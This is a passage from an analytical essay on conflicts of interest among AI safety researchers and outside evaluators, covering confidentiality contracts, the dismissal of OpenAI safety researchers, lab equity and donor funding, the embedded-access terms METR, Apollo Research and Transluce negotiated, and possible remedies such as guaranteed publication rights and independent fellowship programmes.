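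None of these laws gives a former fellow the right to publish a paper or talk to a journalist. Whether a fellow can do either depends on their contract, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has made these contracts public.

### Tomek Korbak's dismissal

Confidentiality rules have a legitimate purpose, but staff who don't know exactly what the rules forbid may say much less than they're allowed to. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 shows how this can happen.

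One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had worked on monitoring the reasoning that AI agents write out during tasks. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and he also openly criticized OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

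The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces Korbak's October 8 post about his dismissal. He wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had said wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

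OpenAI accuses the three safety researchers it fired of mishandling sensitive information. It replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers wrote in a letter that one of them, Mikita Balesni, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI also told the *Wall Street Journal* that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

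Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have good evidence that it can't publish without revealing the information it wants to protect. But the effect on colleagues is much the same either way. Employees who don't know what Korbak did wrong don't know what to avoid, so their safest course is to tell outside evaluators less. OpenAI could have reduced this effect by giving each researcher a specific reason in writing, even without publishing it.

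An embedded resident has more reason to be careful than Korbak had, because if they talk too freely, the lab can turn them down without firing anyone or explaining why.

In November, the three dismissed researchers publicly attacked the terms OpenAI had offered its outside assessors (quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Any contracts they signed evidently don't prevent them from criticising OpenAI's safety policies in public, which is an improvement on the situation before May 2024.

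### Shares

Residencies' published pay is in salaries and stipends, so shares mostly affect participants who move into permanent jobs at the lab. At Anthropic that is a sizeable group, perhaps 70 people so far.

Employees who are paid partly in shares have a financial reason not to harm the company, but a bigger one not to leave before they receive all their shares. Suppose a former fellow now works at Anthropic, owns $1 million in shares, and will receive another $750,000 in shares over the next three years if they stay. Resigning to write a critical paper would cost them $750,000, while the paper itself would cost them $10,000 if it lowered the share price by 1%, and very few papers move a share price at all.

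Staff of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, so a former employee who wants to sell has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Anthropic's shares have traded on a stock exchange since November 19, 2026, and once any temporary ban on sales by insiders ends, former employees can sell them without asking the company. An evaluator could therefore reasonably require new recruits from Anthropic to sell their shares, which would have been hard a year earlier. But staff who keep their shares can now see every day how much bad news reduces the value of their holdings.

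A few people think about whether to accept equity before they join a lab. One Anthropic recruit wrote publicly about whether to refuse it, and decided to accept it for now while thinking further. A critic replied that someone whose work includes evaluating Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose huge sums if the evaluation suggests that more training is unsafe. The critic has a point, but refusing equity is a lot to ask of an individual when the lab could solve the problem by paying its evaluation staff entirely in cash.

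### Donors who made their money at labs

Wealth from lab shares can also influence people who have never owned them. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its staff care about AI safety, so a lot of the money will probably go to safety nonprofits. A former participant who works at such a nonprofit may then depend on donors who would lose money if governments followed the nonprofit's advice and restricted Anthropic.

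Some people in effective altruism fear that even if the donors threaten no one and simply give to work they find sensible, groups that test models for companies might grow quickly while groups that want to halt development stay small. Others expect lab employees to disagree enough to fund a wide range of groups, including critics of their employer, and point out that governments and older foundations are also paying for more safety work. The listing is only weeks old, so nobody can yet say who is right. If the worry is justified, nonprofits that have called for binding limits on AI development should grow more slowly over the next few years than other safety nonprofits.

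METR has tightened its rules on donations from lab employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote that it was open to them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at their direction. It has never accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Even with the stricter rule, it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates* from August 2026. A smaller and less well-known group might not manage without lab employees' money.

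Such a rule doesn't exclude money from investors in labs. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences. Jaan Tallinn, who finances much of the fund's giving, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, also took part. It is unclear whether either still owns shares. This is a much weaker tie than a salary, but it reflects the fact that few rich people cared about AI safety before it became popular, and many of those who did also backed a lab.

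Relying on one donor can be a problem too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, reports in *Funders* that it received about $34.6 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026, including a single grant of $22.7 million. An organisation with this kind of funding can easily oppose a lab, but would find it much harder to publish something that seriously annoyed Coefficient Giving.

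Evaluators also disagree about whether labs should pay them. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee because it thinks evaluation should become a normal industry. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out grants or investments from the labs it evaluates, as well as fees that depend on the result. These rules keep a lab from paying for a particular result, but a lab that dislikes the result can still hire another evaluator next time.

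### Access and the next job

Even a fellow who signed nothing unusual and owns no shares needs a lab's permission to study unreleased models, and only a few labs can grant it.

METR is the best-documented example because it is unusually frank about the problem. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of private information. METR didn't need their approval for the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But it had let every company withdraw silently until late in the process, and it set a fairly high bar for disputing redactions. In some cases METR "refrained from making an unflattering claim" that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced how it designed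 the process and the judgments it made.

Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is normal caution, and METR stands by its conclusions. The companies' ability to leave silently is more troubling, because any of the four could have avoided an embarrassing report that way, and readers would never have known that it had taken part.

OpenAI had even more power over METR's evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol a few months later. It would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information. METR (2026) reported an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the text only for confidential information, and said it had not changed any conclusions because of the review. But METR still told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

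Secrecy also affects work inside the evaluator. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers testing an unreleased model know which company made it, and they use code names when discussing it. This presumably reassures the labs, but it leaves fewer colleagues to notice a mistake or an overly generous judgment.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't independent at all. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works at Constellation, which also hosts some lab staff. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside, and that by this standard METR might have to as well. Gyges also thinks METR is too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can end the arrangement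 whenever it likes.

Gyges is right that METR has no power over Anthropic, but goes too far in treating friendship as proof that the findings are worthless. METR and Redwood Research revealed the scale of the Hugging Face break-in, and in October METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. Both disclosures embarrassed OpenAI, whose cooperation METR needs. The shared offices are still a real problem. They let OpenAI's fellows meet people from other organisations, but also make it awkward to criticise the people at the next desk.

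Barnes and Korbak both worked at OpenAI, and both ended up in disputes or negotiations with labs over what outsiders may know. Korbak can now speak freely about OpenAI as long as he keeps its secrets, but he can no longer see what happens there. Barnes's organisation can see a great deal inside several labs, and has sometimes softened its public statements to keep that access. Oversight probably needs people in both positions, because a former insider's knowledge goes out of date within months and an evaluator with access may not be able to say everything it knows.

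The prospect of future jobs creates a similar pressure, though there is less evidence of it. Jan Leike publicly criticised OpenAI when he resigned in 2024, then joined Anthropic's safety research team. His case is mildly reassuring because it suggests that a critic of one lab can still get a job at another. But competition between labs doesn't help someone who thinks all of them are moving too fast, or who finds a fault they share.

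Researchers could look for this pressure by comparing what former participants publish about the lab that trained them with what they publish about its rivals. If former Anthropic fellows reported serious faults in OpenAI's models twice as often as in Claude, and former OpenAI fellows did the reverse, loyalty or fear would be a likely explanation. Even an equal rate might hide some reluctance, because former fellows may know their own lab's models best and so should be better at finding faults in them.

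### What outside evaluators have negotiated

Outside evaluators have already faced most of these ties, and some have published terms that residents could use as a model. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with "employee-like" access. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic, announced in October, with two of the four that OpenAI announced in November.

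| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, no end date announced | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected evaluations and transcripts |
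| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | People on an approved list; others through OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI makes available |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, set in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | No veto | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof for what staff say | Nothing about internal-only models |
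| Can the evaluator object publicly? | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed | Yes, and it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Yes, and it will report refused requests |

Anthropic's terms are better for an evaluator that wants to publish bad news. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the material and report their conclusions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR is allowed to publish on incidents and the company's practices, as well as on the risks of its models.

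Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both labs had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open late in the talks. Anthropic's terms differ by evaluator. SecureBio, which reviews the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review.

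At OpenAI, the rule about staff conversations could do the most damage. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that managers ignored a warning. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than silence, but readers will learn only that something is missing.

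Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is an unusually complete account of such an agreement. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and desks. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which are the ones outsiders know least about. But its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, a body with authority over the company. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

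Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what is being investigated. OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. A follow-up by Transluce with broader access is planned for early 2027 and will be a fair test of that reply. OpenAI has let outsiders see more than before, and thezvi is right to welcome this and to point out that it isn't what Altman promised.

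The arrangement with Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, raises a different problem. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. But an assessor that could sell itself to the lab it assesses has a financial interest that a rule against owning the lab's shares wouldn't cover.

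### Which remedies could work for residents

Labs and evaluators use several remedies for conflicts of interest, but almost none is known to apply to people who leave a residency.

| Remedy | Use among outside evaluators | Known use in lab residencies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing ties | METR discloses conflicts it can't remove; OpenAI has a protocol for its assessors | No known rule for work after the placement |
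| Recusal or a cool-off period | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest; OpenAI has cool-off rules | None known |
| Selling or refusing shares | Anthropic expects evaluators to hold none of its equity | None known |
| Guaranteed right to publish | METR at Anthropic, subject to narrow redactions | None known, though fellows are expected to produce papers |
| Funding that participants can take elsewhere | Not applicable | None known |

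Disclosure takes almost no effort. *Mother Jones*, for example, tells readers at the end of its article that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so they can allow for some hostility. A former resident who assesses a lab could add one line saying when they trained there, who their mentor was and whether they own shares in it. But a reader who learns that an evaluator once worked under the head of the team being evaluated still can't tell whether the report is too kind. Disclosure is most useful when someone who can choose a different evaluator reads it first.

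Recusal addresses the conflict directly but leaves fewer qualified people to do the work. Suppose an evaluator has ten staff who can assess a frontier model, and six of them trained at Anthropic. If all six recused themselves from work on Anthropic, four would remain, fewer than the six METR now has on that work. A cooling-off period of a year or two would be more practical than a permanent ban, since friendships and gratitude fade and former residents' knowledge goes out of date. Apollo's rule covers financial interests, so it would miss a former fellow who has no shares but hopes for a job. An evaluator could cover this case by keeping people off assessments of a lab while they are applying to it and for some months afterwards.

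Selling shares completely removes the financial stake of the few people who hold them, and it has become feasible for former Anthropic staff since the listing. It is irrelevant to most fellows because it doesn't reduce their dependence on a reference or a mentor's good opinion.

For external participants, a guaranteed right to publish would probably do the most good. A lab could promise to review a paper within, say, 30 days, to remove only information in categories named in the contract, and to let the author say that the lab removed something. Anthropic has accepted much the same terms for METR. METR's staff see far more secrets than a fellow working mostly with public models, so a lab would seem to have little reason to need more control over the fellow's paper than over METR's report. The right should also continue after the placement ends, because a fellow who expects a job offer may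 wait until then to publish an awkward result.

However, no contract can protect a former fellow from quietly losing a mentor's support. Funding that fellows can take elsewhere would help. At Anthropic's rate of $3,850 a week, six more months of funding would cost about $100,000, adding 80% to the direct cost of a fellow. If only the 65% who don't join Anthropic took it, the average cost per fellow would rise by about half. The lab would have to commit the money at the start and let a host organisation pay it out, because a grant that depended on a mentor's approval would prolong the problem. An outside funder could also provide these grants, and could limit them to former fellows who work on neglected topics or join an evaluator.

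### Training without a lab

People can also avoid many of these ties by training at an independent programme. Several run at least once a year, and Larkin gives their current terms.

| Programme | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | $1,250 a week |
| LASR Labs, London | 13 weeks | £15,000 in total |
| Astra, Berkeley | Five months | $8,400 a month |
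| MATS Residency | 6 to 24 months | $155,000 to $285,000 a year |
| ARENA, London | Four to five weeks | None, but it covers travel, accommodation and meals |

The short programmes pay far less than a lab. MATS's stipend is about a third of what Anthropic pays its fellows, and Astra's is about half. That gap will push some people who would have preferred to train elsewhere towards a lab, especially if they have children or debts. ARENA is a training course, not a research placement, but its whole curriculum is free online, so an engineer can find out whether they like the work before giving up a salary.

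The MATS Residency is the only one of these that pays as well as a lab's programme, and it has no preset limit on computing power. It has three tracks, for people from neighbouring fields, researchers who want a two-year staff post, and founders of new organisations. But it takes at most 30 people a year, all of them experienced researchers, so it can't replace the labs' programmes for newcomers.

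Independent training has produced outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, which MATS lists among the organisations its alumni have founded. But many MATS mentors work at labs, and the advisers to its Residency include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. MATS says the Residency might suit, among others, alumni who are "temporarily unable to join a frontier lab", so a lab job is evidently a common ambition there too.
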